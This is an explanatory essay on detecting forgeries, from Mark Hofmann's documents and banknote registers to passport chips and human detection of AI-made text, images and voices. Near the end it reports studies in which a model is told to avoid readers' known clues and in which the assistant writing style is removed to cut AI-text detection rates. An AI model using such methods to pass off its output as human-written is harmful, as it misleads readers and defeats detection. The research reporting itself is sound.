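Mark Hofmann, a dealer in Salt Lake City, was more careful with materials. From 1980 he sold forged documents about the early history of the Mormon church, mixed with genuine ones. His most famous forgery was the "salamander letter" of 1984, in which an early convert, Martin Harris, supposedly described a white salamander where the church's official history has an angel.

Charles Hamilton and Kenneth Rendell had both recognized the Hitler diaries as forgeries, but neither caught Mark Hofmann. Hamilton authenticated the signature on one of Hofmann's letters. Rendell examined another, the salamander letter, and found the ink, paper and postmark consistent with the period, with no indication of forgery. He later added that there had been no evidence that it was genuine either. That fairly described what his tests could show, but the buyers would have benefited from hearing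 it earlier.

Hofmann made his own iron-gall ink, the type commonly used in the early nineteenth century, so that a test for modern ingredients would find nothing wrong. But when the examiner George Throckmorton looked at the ink under a microscope, he saw that its surface had cracked like alligator skin, unlike genuine ink of the period. The cracks were a side effect of the way Hofmann had aged his documents, and he had not anticipated that an examiner would check how the ink had aged.

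He had also prepared for a handwriting comparison. Investigators found that he had also forged a poem that helped authenticate the letter's handwriting, and had placed it in a prayer book once owned by Harris. An examiner who asked where the poem came from would have received a convincing answer. In the Hitler case, by contrast, a simple question about the history of Heidemann's documents might have cast doubt on them.

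Throckmorton benefited from seeing many of the documents together. Three letters that Joseph Smith, the founder of the church, had supposedly written from the same prison were on different paper and in different ink. Nobody had noticed because different experts had authenticated them. Some documents supposedly written by different people were in similar handwriting.

But a murder investigation led to this examination. Hofmann was deep in debt and had promised buyers a collection he did not have, and in October 1985 he killed two people with bombs to gain time. The police then searched his house and found evidence of forgery in the basement. Without the bombings, his documents might have passed as genuine for years longer. The cracked ink is also a kind of surface flaw, though visible only under a microscope, and a later forger who reads about it can try to age his ink differently.

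### How often examiners are right

Famous failures do not show how often examiners make mistakes. Osborn wanted experts to give reasons for their opinions so that a jury could judge them, but an expert can give good reasons and still be wrong. In 2009 the National Research Council complained that researchers had done little to measure how reliable handwriting examiners were. In 2016 a council of presidential science advisers wrote that the only way to find out was to test examiners on samples whose origin was known.

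*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with 86 practising examiners. Each examiner received up to 100 sets of scanned handwriting, each with one questioned sample and one to five samples from a known writer. In just over half the sets, someone other than the known writer had written the questioned sample. The researchers chose pairs that looked alike and left out the easy ones. Smaller tests had been run since at least 1994, but their designs were too different for a direct comparison.

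The examiners gave 7,196 answers in total. The table leaves out the 620 that came from showing them a set for a second time.

| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

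The examiners rarely reached a definite conclusion that was wrong. They wrongly attributed the writing to the known writer in 3.1% of the sets written by different people (false positives), and wrongly ruled that writer out in 1.1% of the sets written by the same person (false negatives). But they were often unwilling to commit themselves, and two of them reached no conclusion in more than half their comparisons.

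The false-positive rate was 8.7% for ten pairs of twins, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. In the hardest pair, 13 of 48 examiners said on first viewing that one twin had written both samples. Including repeat viewings, examiners made 23 such errors on that pair and rated the comparison as easy or very easy in 19 of them, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that the 3.1% was too low. He calculated 8.2% by leaving out the cases without a conclusion and counting "probably written" as an error when the writers were different, because he argued that jurors treat it much like a definite answer. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, corrected his figure to 9.3%, which they had already reported in an appendix. They disputed his claim about jurors and objected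 to reducing the results to one number, since examiners use "probably" to warn that they are unsure.

Both figures are correct, and which matters more depends on how people use the answer. If an employer would dismiss someone because he "probably" wrote a letter, the higher figure matters more. The FBI's laboratory, which employs handwriting examiners, paid for the study and some of its staff helped write it, but the researchers published all the responses, so critics can make their own calculations.

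Prevalence matters here as it does for banknotes. When examiners definitely attributed a sample to the known writer, they were right 93% of the time, but that figure depends on his having written 44% of the samples. If he had written only 10%, the same error rates would make about a third of those attributions wrong.

A second examiner would help. When one examiner wrongly attributed two people's writing to the same person, another examiner who saw the same set made the same definite error only 7.9% of the time. Kukucka objects that in practice the second examiner often knows the first one's conclusion. Checking twice is also less likely to catch errors when the handwriting is very similar. When examiners saw the same set again, they repeated eight of their own false positives, and seven of those involved twins.

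The test did not include signatures or any attempt to imitate or disguise handwriting, so it doesn't show how often examiners would catch someone like Kujau. They would probably make more errors on forgeries, because twins whose writing happens to look alike caused more than three times as many false positives as other pairs, and a forger tries to create such a likeness on purpose. The examiners also had only scans, so they could not run the kinds of ink or paper tests that exposed Kujau and Hofmann.

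### What a text file leaves out

A handwritten letter contains evidence that its writer did not mean to leave, such as the pressure of the pen and the chemistry of the ink. A plain text file contains only character codes, which are the same whoever typed them, and a copy is identical to the original, so an examiner has no physical evidence to examine. Word choice may still reveal something about the writer, but it is also what text generators imitate best.

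Most of the useful traces are outside the text itself. A word-processor file can record its author, its dates and sometimes earlier versions, and it may use a font released after its claimed date. Email servers keep logs. A computer may still hold deleted drafts, which could show whether a document was written over several days or appeared all at once. The US Postal Inspection Service's *Forensic Laboratory Services* describes a unit that examines computers, phones and storage devices, and USPS (2015) mentions equipment that recovers hidden and deleted data from phones.

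These traces are easier to lose or fake than ink. Pasting the text into a new file removes most of them, and changing a computer's clock can give a file a false date. A log kept by another company is harder to tamper with because the person submitting the text doesn't control it. That independence is also why Hitler autographs from the Federal Archives made better exemplars than those from Heidemann's collection.

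Henke's checks of the diaries' content would have worked equally well on a text file, since a nonexistent law is an error in any format. But examiners can look for things that were impossible at the claimed date only if the document is supposed to be old. A report that an AI model wrote this morning has the same advantage as Irving's letters, because it is presented as new and doesn't need to look old.

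## When did records of origin catch what inspection missed, and how were the records abused?

People caught convincing forgeries by checking suspect items against the issuer's record of genuine ones. Fraudsters got round these records by planting false entries in them or by tricking the issuers.

### The bank that did not look

In February 1819 the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States paid a bundle of notes into the Bank of the State of Georgia, which had issued them. The record in the US Supreme Court case *Bank of the United States v. Bank of Georgia* (1825) lists 38 notes that had been raised from $5 to $50 and 40 from $10 to $100. The forger had removed the ink of the old figures and words and put in new ones, leaving the signatures and everything else unchanged. The Georgia bank credited the altered notes as $5,900 in cash and took 19 days to notice the forgery.

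There was evidence that the bank kept a register on its premises listing the date, number, letter, amount and payee of every note it had issued. A clerk who looked up one of the raised $100 notes would have found that the bank had issued it for $10. He could have caught 23 of them without the register, because they bore the letter B, C or D, and every genuine $100 note then in circulation bore the letter A.

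Justice Joseph Story wrote for the US Supreme Court that every bank was known to use secret marks and keep such a register, so it was "bound to know its own paper". Both banks were innocent, but only the Georgia bank had the means to discover the fraud, and the Court made it bear the loss. The ruling gave banks a reason to check their registers. It did little for shopkeepers, who had no register and did not know what the letters meant.

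### A note that had already been paid

A register of banknotes can expose even a perfect copy if it also records which notes have come back. During the Second World War, German intelligence forged British banknotes in Operation Bernhard, mostly with the forced labour of prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. According to The National Archives, the Germans made 8,965,085 notes with a face value of £134.6 million, of which about £10.4 million went into circulation. A Bank of England expert found a couple of imperfections, but thought that even a specialist comparing the forgery with a genuine note would "scarcely notice" them.

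The Bank had hidden small deliberate defects in its notes as secret marks. Collectibles Group's *Operation Bernhard* says that the forgers found about 150 of them, and once found, a mark is easy to copy. But the Bank of England explains that the forgers never worked out its numbering system, so they had to reuse the numbers of genuine notes. The Bank recorded withdrawn notes in ledgers, and a clerk noticed that the note in front of him was already listed as "paid", which meant it had to be a forgery, however good it looked.

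Accounts of this discovery give different dates. The Bank says it detected the first forgery in 1943, after the note had passed through a British bank in Morocco. Tiley, in *The Third Reich's Bank of England*, writes that a bundle of forged £10 notes arrived from the British Bank of West Africa on 24 September 1942. That bank had branches in Morocco, so both accounts may describe the same notes. They probably arrived in 1942, since Tiley gives an exact day. An earlier workshop near Berlin, described by the National Bank of Belgium Museum, could have made them, since The National Archives says the Germans didn't set up the Sachsenhausen works until December 1942. The Bank's date may refer to a later note or a later stage of the inquiry, or may be a mistake.

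The ledger exposed a forgery only if the genuine note with the same number had already come back to the Bank. If the forgery came back first, the Bank would pay it, and the owner of the genuine note would later look like the criminal.

It also protected nobody outside the Bank. German intelligence bought notes on the Lisbon black market for its spies in Britain, unaware that another of its departments had sold forgeries there. By 1945, according to MI5, people in neutral Europe would accept Bank of England notes only at a very large discount.

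### Real notes that nobody had authorised

The Portuguese fraudster Artur Alves Reis persuaded the authorised banknote printer to make notes for him. Wigan (2004), in *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*, describes how Alves Reis planned this in 1924 while in prison for embezzlement and illegal arms dealing. Alves Reis had noticed that no department of the Bank of Portugal was responsible for preventing duplicate numbers.

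Reis pretended to represent the Bank in arranging a secret loan to Angola, then a Portuguese colony. In December 1924 his Dutch associate, Karel Marang, took forged contracts to Waterlow and Sons, the London firm that held the plates for the Bank's 500-escudo note. Waterlow wanted confirmation from the Bank's governor, but it sent the request through Marang. He gave it to Reis, who forged the reply. A letter posted directly to the Bank in Lisbon would probably have ended the scheme.

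Waterlow printed the notes from the Bank of Portugal's own plates. Reis had to supply the serial numbers, which repeated those of notes already in use (Cabinet, 2006). He and his associates spent about 200,000 notes, worth roughly £1 million, or 0.88% of Portugal's GDP. A suspicious bank manager sent one of the notes to the Bank, which replied that it was perfectly good. The note had no physical flaw, but the Bank had never ordered it.

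Reis's use of the money attracted attention. He founded a bank that made enormous loans without needing deposits. He also bought shares in the Bank of Portugal, the only institution that could start proceedings against people who forged its notes. By early November 1925 he controlled 10,000 of the 45,000 voting shares he needed. Later that month the newspaper *O Século* began asking where his bank got its money, and an investigator sent to examine the bank found notes with duplicate numbers. Booker, writing for the Algarve History Association, says a cashier had already found a matching pair by chance in October.

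Duplicate serial numbers are hard to spot in a till but fairly easy to find in a vault. Suppose 400,000 notes are in circulation, well mixed, and each shares its number with exactly one other. A batch of n notes contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, each with about a 1 in 400,000 chance of matching. A batch of 100 therefore contains 0.012 matches on average, so a cashier who compared every note would find one in about 80 batches. A batch of 1,000 contains 1.25 on average, and sorting it by number would reveal at least one match about 71% of the time. Genuine notes without duplicates would make matches rarer, but an occasional afternoon of sorting might still have exposed Reis months earlier.

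By 6 December the Bank's directors had found it almost impossible to tell the good notes from the bad. They withdrew the whole 500-escudo issue and let people exchange their notes until the 26th. The Bank then sued Waterlow, and in 1932 the House of Lords awarded it £610,392.

### False papers in real archives

Paintings have no serial numbers, so buyers look for provenance in old bills of sale, exhibition catalogues and dealers' stock books. From the mid-1980s, the British conman John Drewe exploited this by forging provenance for paintings he had hired John Myatt to make in the style of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and others. Myatt was an artist short of money who had advertised "genuine fakes" in a magazine.

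*Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (Houghton, 2003) explains how Drewe forged a bill of sale. Houghton was in charge of the library and archive at the Tate, the national gallery of British and modern art. Drewe asked an archive for a photocopy of a real document from a suitable gallery and period. He cut out the letterhead, typed the details of an invented sale on an old typewriter, pasted in the archive's stamp and photocopied the result. To a buyer, it looked like a copy of a paper in a national collection.

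Drewe also put forgeries into the collections. He inserted a photograph of a fake Giacometti into a Tate album of works that the Hanover Gallery had handled in the 1950s. At the Tate and the National Art Library, he replaced real exhibition catalogues with his own versions. Archive staff sat a few feet from readers, but they were watching for theft and did not expect anyone to add material. Drewe had also given the Tate £20,000 for cataloguing. Houghton thinks he wanted special status and wanted staff to speed up cataloguing of the papers he planned to misuse.

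The paintings were not especially good, and Myatt used household paint. Houghton writes that one Nicholson expert doubted a picture but decided he must be mistaken when he saw the paperwork. That was reasonable if the paperwork was genuine. People assume that a paper in a public archive has been there for decades and that the painting's seller had no part in producing it or putting it there, so they treat it as independent evidence.

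Suppose an expert thinks a painting is equally likely to be genuine or fake. If 60% of the artist's genuine works appear in the archive but only 1% of fakes do, finding the painting there raises the chance that it is genuine to about 98%. If a forger plants papers for 60% of the fakes too, finding it there should leave the chance at 50%. An expert who doesn't know about the planting will still be about 98% sure. Mark Hofmann had exploited the same assumption with his planted poem.

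People found that Drewe's papers were false by comparing them with something he hadn't touched. The Tate's archivist was asked to confirm that documents shown to dealers were copies of originals in her archive, but she could not find the originals. She first suspected that they had been misfiled or stolen, and only later that they had never existed. The Independent reported that a dealer who had paid £18,000 for a Nicholson watercolour learned it was a forgery when he went to the Tate to check its history.

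The National Art Library at the Victoria and Albert Museum turned out to own a second copy of one of the catalogues. The museum's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) describes how the two differed. The genuine copy listed one Giacometti and had no pictures, while Drewe's listed three and included a picture of one by Myatt. Drewe had rusted the staples and stained the pages, but the differences were clear once someone could compare the copies.

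In 1999 a court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison and Myatt to one. The police had by then traced only about sixty of an estimated 200 fakes, according to *The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century* (Bailey, 1999). The fraud also made honest records less trustworthy. The prosecutor, quoted in *Exploitation of the Tate Archives* (Bailey, 1998), said that corrupting such material "inevitably undermines and taints the whole system". The owner of a genuine Giacometti that appears in the same Hanover Gallery album now has weaker evidence that it is authentic.

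### The signed chip in a passport

Digital signatures make a record harder to alter unnoticed, wherever it is kept. The signer uses a secret private key to sign the record, and anyone can use the linked public key to check the signature. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

An electronic passport uses them as follows.

1. The passport office stores the holder's details and photograph on the chip. It computes a hash of each, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and signs the list of hashes with its private key.
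2. At the border, a machine reads the printed lines on the photograph page and uses them to unlock the chip. This makes it difficult to read a passport secretly in someone's pocket.
3. The machine reads the data, computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed list.
4. It checks the signature with the passport office's public key. It also checks a certificate in which the issuing country vouches for that key.
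5. An officer or a camera compares the signed photograph with the traveller's face.

A forger who replaces the photograph on the chip changes its hash, and he cannot sign a new list of hashes. But he could copy all the data, including the valid signature, onto another chip. To detect such copies, many passport chips also hold a private key of their own that they never reveal, and the matching public key is part of the signed data. The machine sends the chip a random number to sign, then uses the public key to check the signature. A chip that contains only the copied data fails this check because it lacks the private key.

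These checks work only if the border post has the issuing country's certificate. Without it, the machine can read the chip but cannot verify who signed it. The checks also prove only that the passport office signed the data. An office that believed a false birth certificate will issue a valid passport in the wrong name, much as Waterlow printed perfectly good notes for Reis.

### The card that answers a new question each time

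The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it once can make a working card. A payment chip holds a secret key that it never reveals and that the cardholder's bank can also compute. When someone pays, the terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and an unpredictable number. The chip adds a running count of its own transactions and turns everything into a short code. In simplified form,

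code = f(K, amount, date, n, t)

Here K is the secret key, n is the terminal's unpredictable number and t is the count. The function f is easy to compute with K, but without it one can do little better than guess the result. The terminal sends the bank the code and the inputs other than K. The bank repeats the calculation with its own copy of K and approves the payment only if the two codes match.

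A thief who records a £20 purchase learns the right code for one value of n and one value of t. At the next purchase the terminal picks a new n from about four billion possibilities, so the old code is wrong. Even if the same n came up again, the bank could see that it had already received that value of t, just as the clerk with the ledger could see that the Bank had already paid a note. The terminal must choose n unpredictably, because a thief who could guess it could borrow the card briefly and collect the codes he would need later.

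### Where the fraud went

Chips have almost eliminated counterfeit cards in Britain, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which credits them with the decline since 2008. Criminals make most of the remaining copies from the magnetic stripe and typically use them in countries that have not yet adopted chip and PIN. The chip plays no part in remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal types stolen card details into a website or reads them out over the phone.

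| Fraud on UK cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards: losses | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Counterfeit cards: cases | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Remote purchases: losses | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Remote purchases: cases | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 |
| All card fraud: losses | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |

Remote purchases accounted for 71% of card fraud losses in 2025, and counterfeit cards for less than 1%. Losses from both fell between 2016 and 2025, so the figures for those years don't show fraud moving from counterfeit cards to remote purchases. Much of that shift may have happened earlier, while chips were spreading. Online shopping also grew, which would have brought more online fraud in any case. Card fraud fell from 0.084% of card spending in 2016 to 0.057% in 2025, so criminals did not recover everything they lost.

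Remote purchase cases more than doubled, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance partly credits one-time passcodes, which banks send to a customer's phone to confirm a purchase. A passcode is also a fresh challenge, but a person has to answer it, and criminals have become good at persuading people to read the code out. Some criminals go further and persuade the account holder to make the payment herself, so no check on the card or the account would find anything false. Losses from such scams rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, almost as much as losses from all card fraud.

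The passport equivalent would be a move from forged passports to genuine ones in the wrong hands. Some are obtained by deceiving the issuing office. Migration Watch UK, which campaigns for lower immigration, quotes Frontex, the EU's border agency, as saying that chips and other features have made passports harder to forge and that criminals now use false birth or marriage certificates to get real ones. Others belong to somebody who looks like the traveller. A presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports 6,483 such impostors in 2018, an increase of 23%. It also describes morphing, in which software blends two faces into a picture that resembles both people. If a passport office accepts the picture, it will sign it, and both people can use the same genuine passport.

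The evidence that these methods have replaced forgery is much weaker than for cards. Biometric Update reported that European countries caught more than 17,400 people with 22,300 fraudulent documents at the EU's external borders in 2023, but that total doesn't show which methods are growing. *Frontex Annual Risk Analysis 2025/2026* (Riehle, 2025) reports that in 2025 Frontex saw forged documents increasing at airports. In an article about forged Hong Kong and Chinese passports, The Portugal Post (2026) reported 252 cases of document fraud at Portuguese airports in the first four months of 2026, up from 233 a year earlier.

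The EU has also introduced a system that records when foreign visitors enter and leave. Frontex expects smugglers to respond with forged documents, fraudulently obtained ones and impostors, according to VisasNews' *Fake documents, visa misuse and tighter checks*. Smugglers seem likely to switch methods, since a passport chip that is hard to forge makes the alternatives relatively more attractive. But a rise in the number of impostors caught could also mean that officers have started looking for them, and nobody can count the ones who get through.

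### What a record needs

A missing entry doesn't mean much unless the record is complete. Suppose that 1% of items are fake, that no fake appears in the register and that the register covers 95% of genuine items. Among 1,000 items, all 10 fakes and about 50 genuine items will be unlisted. About five out of six unlisted items are genuine, so a checker who rejects them all will mostly turn away honest people.

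The record also has to be hard to alter or add to. A signature exposes later changes, but it doesn't prevent false entries if the signer can be fooled or bribed. A second copy held by someone else helps, as it did at the National Art Library, if a forger cannot easily reach both. Anyone confirming an entry should contact the issuer directly, not through the person who benefits from the answer.

A record of origin helps only if someone consults it. The Bank of Georgia had a good register and the Bank of Portugal could have sorted its notes, but in both cases someone had to decide to look. An online chip payment does not go through until the bank has checked the code, so the check does not depend on the cashier. Where checking is optional, it helps to put the loss on whoever could have checked, as Story did in his 1825 ruling.

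Finally, the record has to be tied to the item. A printed number is a weak tie because anyone can copy it, while a key locked inside a chip is much stronger. A passport also has to be tied to its holder, but it relies on a photograph, so a cousin who looks similar may be able to use it. The weakest tie is a vague description. If an old stock book describes a work only as an abstract composition of 1951, a forger can paint a picture to match the genuine entry without altering the archive.

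## Can people still recognise AI-made text, images and voices?

On average, people do only slightly better than chance at telling AI-made items from real ones. Some people do far better, especially with text, but they rely on patterns in the output of particular AI models, and developers can change those patterns.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is the largest summary of the evidence, pooling results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It counts AI-made text and voices as deepfakes too. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

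| Medium | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices and other audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, so the researchers could not rule out that people were guessing. The preprint *As good as chance* described performance as "consistently at chance level", a stronger claim than the data support. The interval for audio is so wide that listeners might also be fairly good at recognising AI-made audio.

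People are worse at recognising fakes than real items. Using odds ratios instead of accuracy, Diel and colleagues estimated that people catch only 39% of fakes. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people took a survey designed to look like a social media feed. They recognised 64.6% of the real items but only 38.8% of those containing synthetic media. Since they also called 35.4% of the real items fake, they had almost no ability to tell the two apart (a d-prime of about 0.09). People who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than the rest.

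Diel and colleagues finished searching for papers in October 2024, so all the fakes in their analysis predate 2025.

### Newer videos and pictures

For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with a d-prime of 0.66, close to the 0.58 that members of the Dutch public scored when they felt banknotes while blindfolded.

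These results are slightly better than the pooled average for older videos, so they don't show that people have become worse at recognising fakes. But the comparison is loose, because many older studies used face swaps and this one used whole invented scenes. On average, participants predicted their own scores accurately but overestimated how well they did compared with other people. Those who were too sure of their individual answers were more willing to share the clips.

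The average can hide large differences between fakes. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 36 clips. They recognised as AI-made 79% of the clips animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those Veo 3 made from a written description. The two techniques used different software, which may explain the difference. Participants also mistook about half of the real nature scenes for AI.

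Mistaking real footage for AI-made video could matter most in an emergency. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers correctly labelled AI-made crisis videos 60.3% of the time, but they dismissed genuine footage as AI-made 22.8% of the time.

Results for still pictures seem to conflict. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on difficult cases made with Midjourney, and they averaged 54% accuracy. But in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) found an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people who judged real portraits and AI versions made in July 2025. Participants most often mentioned a painting-like look, texture and intuition. Among phone users, those who looked at texture scored about four percentage points higher, other things being equal.

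The choice of pictures probably explains much of this gap. Pavão selected the most deceptive images, while Kim and Kim used AI copies of ordinary photographs and gave people four practice rounds with the answers. A fraudster can also generate twenty pictures and use the most convincing one, so Pavão's result may be the better guide to deliberate deception. Kim and Kim's result may better reflect how well people can judge pictures that weren't chosen to fool them.

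*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same portraits, reported that accuracy also fell with age, from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties. The best AI model reached 92.8%.

### Where people beat the software

People sometimes detect deepfake videos better than software does. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, then swapped the faces using publicly available tools. One hundred people judged a sample of the videos with an average accuracy of 0.78. The 95 automated detectors averaged 0.54, hardly better than guessing. On a standard set of more professional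 videos, people scored 0.74 and the detectors 0.61.

The detectors had been trained on other collections of videos, so their failure here mainly shows that they did not generalise to unfamiliar footage. A study reported in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* found a similar pattern. On photographs of faces, people did no better than chance, while two algorithms averaged 97% and 79% accuracy. On videos, people were right about 63% of the time, and the same algorithms did no better than chance.

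Combining several people's judgements of each home video raised accuracy to 0.93. The group was still confidently wrong about eight videos, all of them fakes that it took for real. These were the most convincing face swaps, the kind a deceiver would want to use. Adding the software's output removed these confident errors but left overall accuracy about the same. It is unclear whether people would do as well on newer fakes in which software has generated the whole scene.

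### Listeners have become more suspicious

The clearest change for voices is that people recognise fewer genuine recordings. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) describes a test of 1,768 people on fakes from 138 speech systems and compares it with a study from 2021. Listeners recognised 71.2% of the fakes, close to the earlier 72.9%, but only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. As a result, d-prime, a measure of how well listeners distinguish real from fake, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. The two studies used different listeners and recordings, but we would expect this drop if people had heard a lot about fake voices and better fakes gave them fewer clues.

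A voice clone also has to sound like the particular person it copies. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people judged a clone and a real recording to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026), a larger study, found that listeners were harder to fool: in 41% of responses, they judged a clone and a real recording of the same public figure to be different people. A victim on the phone usually has only a memory to compare the voice with, and may be frightened.

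Training has not helped much so far. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that a brief course changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make listeners better at identifying them. Skill with one medium may not help with another, as the title of *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* indicates. Other kinds of help have had more encouraging results. Diel and colleagues pooled experiments that gave people feedback or AI assistance, or exaggerated the flaws in the fakes, and found an average accuracy of 65%.

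### Readers who can tell

Some readers are very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether short non-fiction articles were written by AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged 51.7% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five who often used it for writing caught 92.7% and flagged only 4%, without any training or feedback. Those five then judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

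The experienced readers most often mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", followed by sentence structure, such as lists of three. They also noticed quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. One reader noticed that the models kept inventing people with the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

The inexperienced readers used less reliable signs. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as evidence of AI, and thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically. The experienced readers knew that AI text usually has fewer grammatical errors, so they were suspicious of flawless grammar, which an editor looking for carelessness would have found reassuring.

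The researchers then gave a newer model, o1-pro, a guidebook of the readers' own clues and told it to avoid them. The majority vote of the five readers was still right about all 60 articles in that round, because the readers looked for different things. But one reader, who took contractions and slang as signs of human writing, had caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles before it had the guidebook and caught none afterward.

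### Do these clues survive newer models?

Russell and colleagues used models from 2024. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer writing, but with AI models as the readers. Fifteen models from three generations each wrote 1,000 texts and judged all the texts. The 2026 models caught most of the writing by their own generation, but on average they missed 13.4% of it, about twice the 6% to 7% they missed from older models. They wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human texts as AI-written.

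The models disagreed about what the clues meant. DeepSeek-V3 treated the detail and coherence of a text on medical malpractice as signs of a human author, while its successor cited predictable transitions and a uniform tone, and correctly identified the text as AI-generated. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but they suggest that a list of clues is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how to interpret them.

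Other results show that AI prose still differs from human prose. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the best current models can tell with 94% to 95% accuracy whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of prose. People may no longer be able to do this, since software may pick up patterns that readers miss.

The typical AI style may also be easy to remove, because it comes largely from the second stage of a model's training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared models before and after the second stage. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 9.2% of the texts the models produced before that stage and 98.5% of those they produced after it.

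The researchers then averaged each model's internal activity before and after the second stage, and took the difference as a direction representing the assistant style. Removing activity along that direction as the model wrote cut Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of eleven models, and by 6 points or less for two others.

This lowered the quality somewhat, but an AI judge still found the altered text more fluent and relevant than text from before the second stage. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, and the researchers tested it on software detectors, not on experienced readers. Even so, the result suggests that much of the familiar style is a by-product of training, like the missing blink in early deepfakes, and that machines can write without that style.

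### A limit on any detector

If AI text became similar enough to human text, no person or program could reliably tell them apart. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) calculated a limit on how well anyone or anything could distinguish the two at a given degree of similarity.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much AI text and human text differ statistically. It is the largest gap, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that an AI text falls into the set and the chance that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

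A detector flags some set of texts, so its catch rate H can exceed its false-alarm rate F by at most TV. H also can't exceed 1. Now plot the highest possible H for every F from 0 to 1. The line starts at TV, rises to 1 when F reaches 1 − TV, and stays there. The area beneath it is

(1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

This area is the upper limit on the detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595. At that TV, a teacher willing to wrongly flag 1% of human essays could catch at most 11% of the AI essays.

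The formula doesn't show how large TV is or that it will shrink, but the experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives some idea of its size. Their best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 99.2% of the time on equal numbers of human and AI texts, so H exceeded F by about 0.98. TV for those texts must have been at least that large, which left almost no theoretical obstacle to detection. The human texts came from a public dataset, however, so the model may have seen some of them in training. TV would be smaller if users edited the output or asked the model to imitate a particular writer.

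Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that small differences add up over many samples. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones, and the two kinds of text are otherwise identical. TV is then 0.1, and someone judging a single text would be right 55% of the time. But someone with 100 independent texts from one source could count how many contained the phrase and be right about 84% of the time. With 400 texts, that rises to about 98%.

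This could help a website check an account that has posted hundreds of reviews. It is less useful to a teacher with one essay, although a long essay gives more evidence than a short one. It also requires all the texts to come from the same source, so a fraudster can evade it by opening a new account for each message. Digital watermarking is another way around the limit, because it deliberately makes AI text differ from human text.

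### Phishing without spelling mistakes

Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links. The public learned to look for bad spelling in these emails, but AI can now easily correct it.

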